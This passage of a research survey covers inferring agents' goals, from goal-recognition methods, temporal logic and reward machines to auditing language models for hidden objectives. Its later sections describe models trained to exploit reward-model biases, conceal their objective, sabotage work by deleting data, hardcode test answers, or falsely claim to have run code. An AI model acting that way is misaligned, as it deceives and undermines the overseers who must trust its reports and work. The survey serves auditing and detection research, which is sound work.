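The number β sets how strongly the agent prefers lower-cost plans, as in the Boltzmann rule. The program multiplies each result by the goal's initial probability and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Once the agent has taken six steps across the grid, following the observed path costs 3.17 more than the best alternative if its goal is A, and 0.83 more if its goal is C. If β is 1 and the two goals started out equally likely, C is about 7.5 times as likely as A.

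Ramírez and Geffner tried this on six kinds of problem, two of which involved agents with suboptimal plans. When they used an exact planner and supplied at least half of the actions, the true goal was always among those ranked most likely. But the probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1, so any other goal gets a probability of zero, however badly the listed goals fit the actions.

Recent work still uses a fixed list of candidate goals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the problem with a finite set of candidates that includes the true goal. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) covers goals made up of subtasks, and can recover the complete set of explanations by testing each candidate separately. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026)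 skips whole groups of candidates once none of them can beat the best ones found. Like DENDRAL's early pruning, this saves work without changing the result.

### A language with 27 goals

A fixed list contains only goals that someone thought to write down. If researchers instead define a language for goals, a program can generate every combination of its terms, including ones that nobody has considered.

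Suppose an agent walks from left to right along a row of cells. A cell may hold a coin, be at the right end, or be yellow. A goal requires, rules out, or ignores each of these three properties, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 goals. The agent declares itself finished at the first cell that meets its goal. The 27 goals are all different, because for any two of them, some kind of cell would meet one and not the other.

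On its first run, the agent passes several plain cells and finishes at a yellow cell with a coin at the right end, so its goal cannot require the absence of any of these three properties. Each property is either required or irrelevant, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 goals. The three cannot all be irrelevant, because the agent would then have finished at the first plain cell. Seven goals remain: a coin, the right end, yellow, and the four combinations of these.

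Halfway through its second run, the agent passes a yellow cell with a coin. A goal that required only a coin, only yellow, or both would have stopped it there, so the goal must be one of the four that require the right end. The agent then finishes at a right-end cell that has no coin and isn't yellow. This eliminates the three goals that also require a coin, yellow, or both, leaving only the right end.

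Moving the coin in CoinRun gave similar evidence, but here the observer has also excluded every other goal in the language. The result still depends on the language, which has no word for "or". The goal "the right end, or a coin that isn't yellow" also fits both runs. There are eight kinds of cell, and a goal could accept any set of them, so a language with "or" would have 2^8 = 256 goals. The two runs show how the agent treats four of the eight kinds. A goal could accept or reject each of the other four, so 2^4 = 16 goals would remain instead of one.

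Even the larger language leaves out goals that aren't about the cell. If both rows had ten cells, the agent's goal might be to finish after nine steps. Testing the agent on a longer row would expose this goal, but an observer who trusts the list has no reason to do so, because only one goal is left on the list.

### Goals that describe a sequence of events

A language has to cover time to express "finish after nine steps". Linear temporal logic does this by adding operators such as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". A delivery robot's goal might be "always, if you pick something up, eventually deliver it". The language has infinitely many formulas, so researchers limit their size (the number of symbols) and depth (how many temporal operators are nested inside one another). The nine-step goal would need nine nested "next" operators.

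Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, searched such a language for differences between trained reinforcement learning policies. Their program, PriTL, generates formulas from the smallest upward and discards redundant ones, such as "eventually, eventually *a*". It then calculates how likely each policy is to satisfy each formula, and looks for the smallest formula that policies trained on one task are more likely to satisfy than policies trained on another.

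The limits were size 10 and depth 2. Roy and colleagues proved that if any single formula within these limits separates the two groups by more than a set margin, here 0.05, the program finds a smallest such formula. The guarantee does not cover combinations of several formulas, because the program tries only the most promising combinations.

The tests used a slippery 8 × 8 grid with holes and two campsites. Ten policies had learned to reach the first campsite and avoid the holes, and ten had learned only to reach the campsite. In under two seconds, the program tested 24 formulas and found that the first group had more than a 76% chance of never entering a hole. The largest search compared policies trained to reach both campsites with policies trained to reach only one. Pruning reduced the 7,314 formulas in this search to 476 that needed testing, and the search took 24 seconds.

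The result for the first pair of groups omits the campsite, which was half of the task, because both groups had learned to go there. The program searches for what distinguishes two sets of policies, which may be only part of either set's goal.

An exhaustive search is also informative when it fails. Roy and colleagues compared two versions of a protocol in which two parties exchange secrets. When the parties exchanged more than five secrets, the program found no formula, so the researchers could conclude that no single formula of size at most 6 and depth at most 2 separated the versions by the required margin.

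A newer method keeps every formula that fits. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a program that learns a requirement by asking a teacher about examples. It works as follows:

1. The program lists all formulas within the limits that agree with the teacher's answers so far, and takes a smallest one as its current guess.
2. It picks another formula from the list and looks for a sequence of events that one of the two accepts and the other rejects.
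3. If there is no such sequence, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the program drops the duplicate.
4. Otherwise it asks the teacher whether the sequence is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas, and often many others.
5. It repeats this until it cannot distinguish any remaining formula from its guess.

Step 3 serves the same purpose as DENDRAL's canonical forms. For this logic, a program can always determine whether two formulas are equivalent, given enough time. Roy and Huang proved that the method finds the right requirement if that requirement is within the limits. These steps always use fewer questions than there are distinct requirements on the list.

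In practice it was much smaller. They tested 36 requirements, with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas, and the program identified all 36 when it compared its guess with every rival. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 in simulated environments, where formulas that differ only on impossible sequences count as the same.

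In these tests, the program had two advantages that someone observing an agent would usually lack. Roy and Huang set the size limit one symbol above the size of the true formula, and their simulated teacher knew the requirement and could judge any sequence the program proposed. In the 27-goal example, the agent took the teacher's place by declaring when it was finished, which most agents don't do.

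Records can also contain errors. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for this by treating each recorded sequence as a group of possible ones. If the record shows event *a* and then event *b*, and may contain at most one error, the group consists of the record itself and four versions with one event added or removed. The method looks for the smallest formula that fits at least one sequence in each group, and it can tolerate a preset fraction of groups that don't fit.

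### Reward machines

An agent that patrols four rooms in order may leave the same spot in different directions, depending on which room comes next. A reward function that depends only on the agent's position cannot explain this. A reward machine can, because it adds a small memory. The machine has a fixed number of nodes, and events such as entering a room move it from one node to another. The reward depends on the current node and the event.

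Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer reward machines from an agent's behavior. The observer never sees the rewards or the machine's nodes, but knows how likely the agent is to take each action in each position after each possible history of rooms up to a certain length. If the agent acts differently in the same position after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. Each such pair becomes a constraint on the machine.

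A program called a SAT solver then looks for a machine that meets all the constraints, starting with one node and adding more until it finds a solution. To list every solution of a given size, Shehab and colleagues rule out each machine the solver finds and run the solver again until it finds no more.

The patrol task used a grid of 16 cells and histories of up to six steps. The solver found six machines with four nodes. All six were the true machine, differing only in how the nodes were numbered. There were six because the starting node is fixed and the other three can be numbered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. DENDRAL avoided this kind of redundancy by giving each molecule one name.

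Shehab and colleagues proved that the method recovers a machine that behaves the same as the true one if the observer knows an upper limit on the number of nodes and the histories are long enough. The guaranteed length is the number of positions times the square of the node limit, which is 16 × 4² = 256 steps for the patrol task, although six were enough.

Another task left much more ambiguity. A robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. More than 1,000 machines with at most four nodes fit its behavior. The robot acted at random once it succeeded or failed, so its later behavior didn't show which had happened. A machine with only three nodes also fit, so a search that stops at the smallest solution would miss the true machine, which has four.

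Only the arrangement of nodes comes from a finite list. The rewards are ordinary numbers, and a separate step finds values for them that make the agent's behavior optimal. The method also assumes the agent balances reward against randomness according to a known formula.

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), Shehab and colleagues also stopped telling the observer which cells belong to which room, so it has to infer this together with the machine. With six-step histories, 1,152 solutions fit the patrol task. Using all histories of up to nine steps reduced them to 36, which again differed only in the names of nodes and rooms. But there were about 414 million pairs of histories at that length, which took nearly 25 gigabytes to store, and solving the problem with only a sample of the pairs still took about two hours.

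The researchers got the same 36 solutions in about half the time by choosing which longer histories to examine. The program looks for pairs of histories on which the remaining candidates disagree as evenly as possible, so that one observation can eliminate about half of them. With the larger of two sample sizes, 96.6% of trials reached the 36 solutions. In a warehouse task, more than 150,000 candidates fit at the starting length, and the researchers kept only 10,000, so the search was no longer exhaustive, though it still found the right machine.

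### Listing every program

An observer who worries about leaving out a goal could represent goals as programs in a general programming language. Each program would take a record of events and return whether the agent has achieved the goal. Any goal with a precise step-by-step test can be written this way, including "finish after nine steps".

Every program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs can be put on one list, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. If programs consist of zeros and ones, there are 2 strings of length one, 4 of length two, and about 2.1 million of length 20 or less. Some strings are not valid programs, but every valid program is somewhere on the list. The list is complete in that sense, but it has three defects that DENDRAL's lists did not have.

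The list of candidate goals can be infinite. If a program fits everything the agent has done so far, so does the same program with an added instruction to reverse its answers after step one million, or after step one million and one, and so on. Each version is a different goal, so elimination never leaves just one. Without a size limit, temporal logic also has infinitely many formulas, and a search for one that fits might never stop. Roy and colleagues note that their size limit guarantees that the search ends.

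**No program can remove all the duplicates.** Take the goal "reach the right end" and any program Q. Define a second goal that is the same, except that after *t* steps the agent runs Q for *t* steps, and if Q has stopped, the goal counts as met wherever the agent is. If rows can be any length, the two goals are identical exactly when Q never stops. A program that could always recognize identical goals could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which has been known to be impossible since Alan Turing's work in 1936. So no program can compute a canonical form for every goal on the list.

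**A test may never finish.** A candidate program might run forever on the agent's record without producing an answer. The observer can run many candidates by giving each a little time in turn, so that one endless program doesn't hold up the rest. This eventually confirms every candidate that fits. But the observer often cannot tell whether an unfinished candidate will ever finish, and so cannot safely reject it.

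Limits on program length and running time make the list finite and ensure that every test ends. The observer is then searching a bounded language again, which leaves out any goal that needs a longer or slower program.

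## What would a complete space of objectives for a neural network need?

DENDRAL's lists also had a size limit, but chemists did not have to choose it. They measured the molecular formula, which fixed the number of atoms before anyone considered a structure. This was one of five features that made a complete list possible. Trained neural networks have only rough substitutes for them:

| What the list needs | In DENDRAL | Closest equivalent for a neural network |
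|---|---|---|
| A fixed vocabulary | Chemical elements | Features found in the network's internal states |
| Rules of combination | Valence | Adding features together |
| A measured limit on size | Molecular formula | Number of parameters |
| A test for sameness | Canonical form | Comparing what happens when each feature is missing |
| Early exclusion | BADLIST | Brief training on examples of a suspected behavior |

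These substitutes can only help if the network has an objective to describe.

### Does a neural network have an objective?

A pure sample contains one kind of molecule, so a chemist can assume that one structure explains the whole spectrum. If the sample is a mixture, no single structure will. A large language model may be more like a mixture, with no single objective that explains all of its behavior.

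In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues argued that language models have coherent preferences. According to *Incoherent Values?* (2026), they asked models to choose between pairs of statements and found that a utility function could represent the choices. The function gives each option a number, and the model usually chooses the option with the higher one. They also reported that larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences.

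*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) got a similar result with seven newer models. The researchers fitted a utility function to some of each model's choices, and it correctly predicted 94.4% of the other choices on average. But as the title suggests, a model can consistently prefer an outcome that does not work as an incentive.

A ranking that fits one set of options may also fail to extend to new ones. *Incoherent Values?* tests this with "ladders", in which each statement improves on the one before. A ladder might run from saving one animal to saving a hundred. If a model's preferences are coherent, higher steps should win more often against a fixed set of 30 other statements. The results for 100 ladders cast doubt on whether the models had coherent values.

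Preferences can also depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently across deployment contexts. One possible reason is that language models learn to predict text by playing characters, or personas. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a theory in which a model infers which persona suits the context and responds as that persona would. If so, a model could have a different goal for each persona.

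Even a persona's stated goal may not explain what the model does. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had the objective of maximizing quarterly returns and could conceal information. Concealment protected the gains in some versions and forfeited them in others. A model that pursued the objective should have concealed less when concealment forfeited the gains. In one set of tests, the persona instead increased Gemma's concealment by 12 percentage points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. This is weak evidence, because the models had done poorly on checks of whether they represented the payoffs correctly.

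Some failures may not come from a goal at all. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A wrong goal might explain why a model makes the same mistake every time (error that is all bias), but no goal hypothesis will predict answers that scatter at random around the right one (error that is all variance). *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured a related property, the extent to which models use their abilities to achieve a given goal. Most of the models tested did not use their abilities fully.

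Researchers have trained a network in which one objective explains many behaviors. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from a reward model, a program that grades answers during training. The reward model had dozens of biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate, and the language model learned to exploit them. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a replica with 52 such behaviors. At least one had appeared without direct training, so the objective helped predict behavior in new situations.

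Networks can therefore have coherent objectives, but an observer cannot assume that a given network has just one. A more cautious hypothesis would state which goal applies in each context, which makes the list of possible hypotheses much longer. If any of the 27 goals in the language for an agent in a row of cells could apply in each of ten contexts, there would be 27^10 combinations, or about 206 trillion.

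### Can features serve as atoms?

While a network processes an input, the state of each layer is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here x is the state, each d is a fixed pattern, and each f(x) is the amount of that pattern in the state. Most of these amounts are zero. Researchers call the patterns features and name each one after the inputs that activate it, such as texts about cats.

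Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, quote an earlier hope that sparse autoencoders could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". To test this, they trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network and the same data, changing only the random starting values. For the language model Llama 3 8B, they compared dictionaries of about 131,000 features, and only 30% of the features had a close match in the other dictionary. They also made nine dictionaries for a smaller model, and on average about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so each dictionary had missed meaningful features.

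Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found two further problems. Smaller dictionaries were incomplete, because adding certain features from a larger one made them describe the network's states more accurately. Many features were also not atomic. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

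Compound features arise because the training method favors descriptions that use few features at a time. Six features are enough to represent three colors and three shapes, but describing a blue square then takes two of them. A larger dictionary can include a separate feature for each of the nine combinations, so describing a blue square takes only one.

Results from 2026 are more favorable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the older language model GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another dictionary about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones mattered less to the network's predictions. Removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Together, the unstable features also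 covered much the same part of the network's state space each time, like different pairs of axes drawn on the same sheet of paper.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that true atoms exist. They assume that every state is a sum of at most K features from a fixed dictionary, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that any smaller dictionary that describes every state exactly must use at least 2K features for some states. For example, someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree", but would then need extra words to describe a tree on its own.

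The theory predicts that common features persist as dictionaries grow. In two models that convert text into lists of numbers, Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in dictionaries of all five larger sizes, up to about 131,000 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

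These findings make it more plausible that some features belong to the network and not just to one training run of the autoencoder, but they don't show that any dictionary is complete.

Even a complete dictionary of features would not be a vocabulary of goals. A feature for coins shows that a network represents coins, but not whether it tries to collect them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an automated investigator features from a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions about coding and did not find the cheating.

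### What are the rules for combining features?

Valence permits only 790 ring-free graphs for C8H16O, but no comparable rule limits how a network's features can be combined. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, each description used up to 64 of 16,384 features. There are about 10^180 ways to choose 64, and addition alone rules none of them out. A sum of features also describes the network's state at one moment, whereas a goal has to connect many situations and actions.

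Formal languages such as temporal logic have precise rules for combining terms, but their basic terms are events that people have already defined, such as entering a room. To describe a chatbot's objectives this way, researchers would need an equally clear test for events such as "the user is misled".

*Where is the Mind?* suggests another possible rule. A model's dispositions may be combinations of several persona vectors, which are directions in its internal states that affect its character across contexts. Some regions in the space of combinations may be stable and correspond to coherent personas. If so, stability could permit some combinations and exclude others, as valence does for atoms. This hypothesis concerns how personas are organized and does not yet provide a procedure for generating them.

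### Why doesn't the number of parameters limit the list?

A network has a finite number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If it has 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, there are 2^128,000,000,000 possible networks with the same design. This number has more than 38 billion digits, but it is finite, so a program could in principle list all the networks.

A list of every possible network would not help, even if a computer could finish it. Researchers who have a network's parameters already know which entry it is. They need to know which goal describes it, and the list doesn't include goals. As with the person at the vending machine, many pairs of planner and goal could explain the same network.

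The number of parameters in a network does not limit how complicated its goal can be. A small network could have the goal of carrying out whatever instructions are in a certain file, and the file could be any length.

Chemists could measure a molecule's mass, but researchers have no comparable measurement of how complicated a network's goal is, so they have to choose a limit on that complexity themselves.

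### When are two descriptions the same?

Researchers can compute canonical forms for reward functions, but a trained network does not contain an explicit reward function to put into that form. They can compare its features instead. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this for networks that process images. Li removed a feature and measured the change in the network's output, then put it back and removed its closest match from another dictionary. The error was

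ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change from removing the original feature, δ′ is the change from removing its match, and the sums cover all the test images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differed by at most half the size of the original change.

Between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. The rest failed, so features that look alike can have different effects. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an autoencoder with random directions, so the test detects real similarity.

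A test with a tolerance cannot replace a canonical form, though. Suppose features A, B and C change the output in the same direction, by 1, 1.4 and 1.8 units. B might match A, and C might match B, but C might not match A because their effects differ by too much. A program removing duplicates would then have no consistent way to count the different features.

Researchers often use a language model to decide whether two English descriptions state the same goal. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, used one to judge whether an investigator's guess captured a model's true behavior. This is practical for scoring a few guesses, but it doesn't guarantee that two goals are the same.

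### Can researchers exclude a whole class of goals at once?

When DENDRAL rejected a partial structure, it could also rule out every molecule it would have built from that structure. An equivalent test for goals would rule out, for example, every goal that involves sabotage, whatever triggers the sabotage.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, describe a possible test. They briefly train a model on obvious examples of a suspected behavior while allowing only a small, random fraction of its trainable parameters to change. If the model already has a hidden tendency toward that behavior, it should pick it up more easily. They measure this as

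R = score after training a fraction of the parameters / score after training all of them

The score measures how strongly the model shows the behavior. A value of R near 1 means changing a few parameters worked almost as well as changing them all.

The language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, although none of the researchers' ordinary test prompts revealed this. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this behavior, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviors.

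The method can also work when the examples do not match the hidden behavior exactly. One AuditBench model's hidden behavior was skepticism of specific laws on AI. Kane and colleagues trained this model on responses that dismissed safety checks and called for rapid AI deployment, and it learned them more easily than a comparison model did. One test might therefore cover several related tendencies.

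However, nobody knows how large such a group is, and the method requires a comparison with another model or behavior. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. A low value of R only makes a tendency less likely, whereas chemists knew exactly which molecules they had excluded when DENDRAL rejected a partial structure.

### How do researchers find hidden objectives today?

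Marks and colleagues also trained their model with the chocolate recipes to conceal its objective, then used it in a blind audit. Four teams investigated the model for concerning behavior without knowing the objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth team, which did not, could only converse with the model and had no access to its parameters or training data.

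The teams formed hypotheses from odd responses, internal features and documents in the training data, not from a list of possible objectives. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the successful interpretability tools in this game worked by helping investigators trace strange behavior to the training data that caused it.

AI systems have since played the same game. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an automated investigator that could converse with the model, search its training data and examine its features. The investigator often settled on an early hypothesis and failed to consider others. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings worked better.

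The 2026 method does not need the training data. One copy of a language model describes an internal state in words, and another copy reconstructs the state from the description. Training improves both copies until the descriptions contain enough information for an accurate reconstruction. An investigator can then read the descriptions for clues about the objective, although some descriptions contain false claims.

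| Investigator | How often it found the objective |
|---|---|
| Human teams | 3 of 4 teams |
| One AI agent with access to training data | 13% of attempts |
| Many such agents with pooled findings | 42% of attempts |
| AI agent with descriptions of internal states, without training data | 12–15% of attempts |
| AI agent with other interpretability tools, without training data | Under 3% of attempts |

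In January 2026, Anthropic researchers studied a narrower question, whether a blind audit could catch models that openly sabotage the company's work (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three models to commit sabotage, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from roughly 700 different starting instructions, and a human auditor reviewed the results.

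The auditor correctly classified all five models within two hours. The agent's own summary and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this evidence was hard to find among thousands of conversations. The auditor found it by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores.

The 700 instructions described situations to try, not possible goals. They could reveal a goal nobody had thought of, but only if one of the situations happened to trigger it. The task was also easier because the auditor only had to decide whether each model was a saboteur.

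Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of hidden behaviors. They trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviors and four training methods, and also trained them not to confess. An automated investigator examined each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another language model to write varied opening passages for the examined model to continue.

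One study concluded that checking evidence for a hypothesis is easy, but "generating the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities ...". One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but investigators interpreted it as flattery. Other investigators took their hypotheses from what a tool showed them. Those who read one set of summaries often tested for self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries almost never considered.

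### Measuring how often the true goal is proposed

Models with implanted goals let researchers test a goal generator separately from the rest of an audit. For each test model, they can record every hypothesis the generator proposes and check whether the true goal is among them. The coverage after k proposals is

coverage(k) = test models whose true goal is among the first k proposals / all test models

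A generator's score should account for how many goals it proposes, because otherwise it could score well by producing an enormous list. Researchers can separately measure how often an investigator chooses the right goal once it has been proposed. Asher and colleagues made the same distinction for molecules in their study of mass spectra.

Shenoy and colleagues, for example, trained hundreds of versions of a language model to have known behaviors, then trained an add-on that makes these versions describe their own behavior. On AuditBench, the add-on gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, or 89%. An automated investigator that used the add-on succeeded in only 59% of attempts. When the investigator left the right hypothesis out of its ten guesses, the add-on could therefore often have supplied it.

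The results were worse for the replica of Marks and colleagues' model. The add-on described 16 of the 52 behaviors, but in 100 responses it never mentioned the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from the reward model. A generator that covers behaviors well can still cover goals poorly.

Coverage can also apply to a list of failures in one system. *PROBE* (2026) tests automated auditors on an AI agent that is supposed to follow 20 policies, which the auditors do not see. An auditor's score is the share of these policies that it gets the agent to violate at least once in 50 conversations. An auditor that gets the agent to violate 12 of them scores 60%, and repeated violations of the same policy do not raise the score.

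A high score on a few test goals is not strong evidence of completeness. A generator that misses 19% of goals would have about a 5% chance of proposing the right goal for all 14 behaviors in AuditBench, even if those behaviors were a random sample of the goals that models might have. To show with 95% confidence that a generator misses fewer than 1% of goals, researchers would need to test it on 299 independent goals and see no failures.

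People chose the available test goals, so they are not a random sample. A generator might do well on them and still miss the kinds of goals that people have not thought of. Researchers could partly avoid this by drawing test goals at random from a formal language, but the language would still limit which goals could be drawn.

Implanted goals may also be easier to find than goals that develop during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes only a small part of a model's internal states, which may leave obvious traces. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that test models should reliably show the intended behavior, keep their general abilities, and avoid unrealistic signs of the extra training in their text and internal states. Most of the earlier studies it lists measured the behavior but not whether the internal states looked natural.

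### Where is a partial guarantee realistic?

Narrow agents are the easiest case. Engineers who build a warehouse robot can define the rooms, objects and events that matter, and set a limit on how much the robot needs to remember. A program can then search every reward machine within that limit. If the robot has a camera and a neural network to interpret the images, its goal might depend on something the engineers left out, such as the color of the floor.

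Developers could also build a system that stores its goal as a formula in a formal language, with a planning program that reads the formula and chooses actions to satisfy it. Every possible goal would then be a formula in that language, and people could read the current one directly. This would not work for a network that was only rewarded for satisfying a formula during training, since it might learn a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

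For large language models, a more realistic aim is to rule out a fixed list of dangerous goals, such as sabotaging safety research or concealing mistakes. Auditors would need a reliable test for each goal on the list, but they would not need to identify the model's actual goal or list every alternative.

False alarms become more likely as the list grows. If a list has 20 entries and the test for each one wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, assuming the errors are independent. Auditors could make the tests less sensitive, but they would then miss more dangerous models.

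Kane and colleagues' method suits this task because auditors have to name a behavior but don't need to know what triggers it. Its failures show why a negative result is hard to interpret. One test model had a hidden tendency to leave tasks unfinished. When the researchers trained 5% of its parameters on examples of that behavior, the model had trouble learning it, much as the models without the tendency did.
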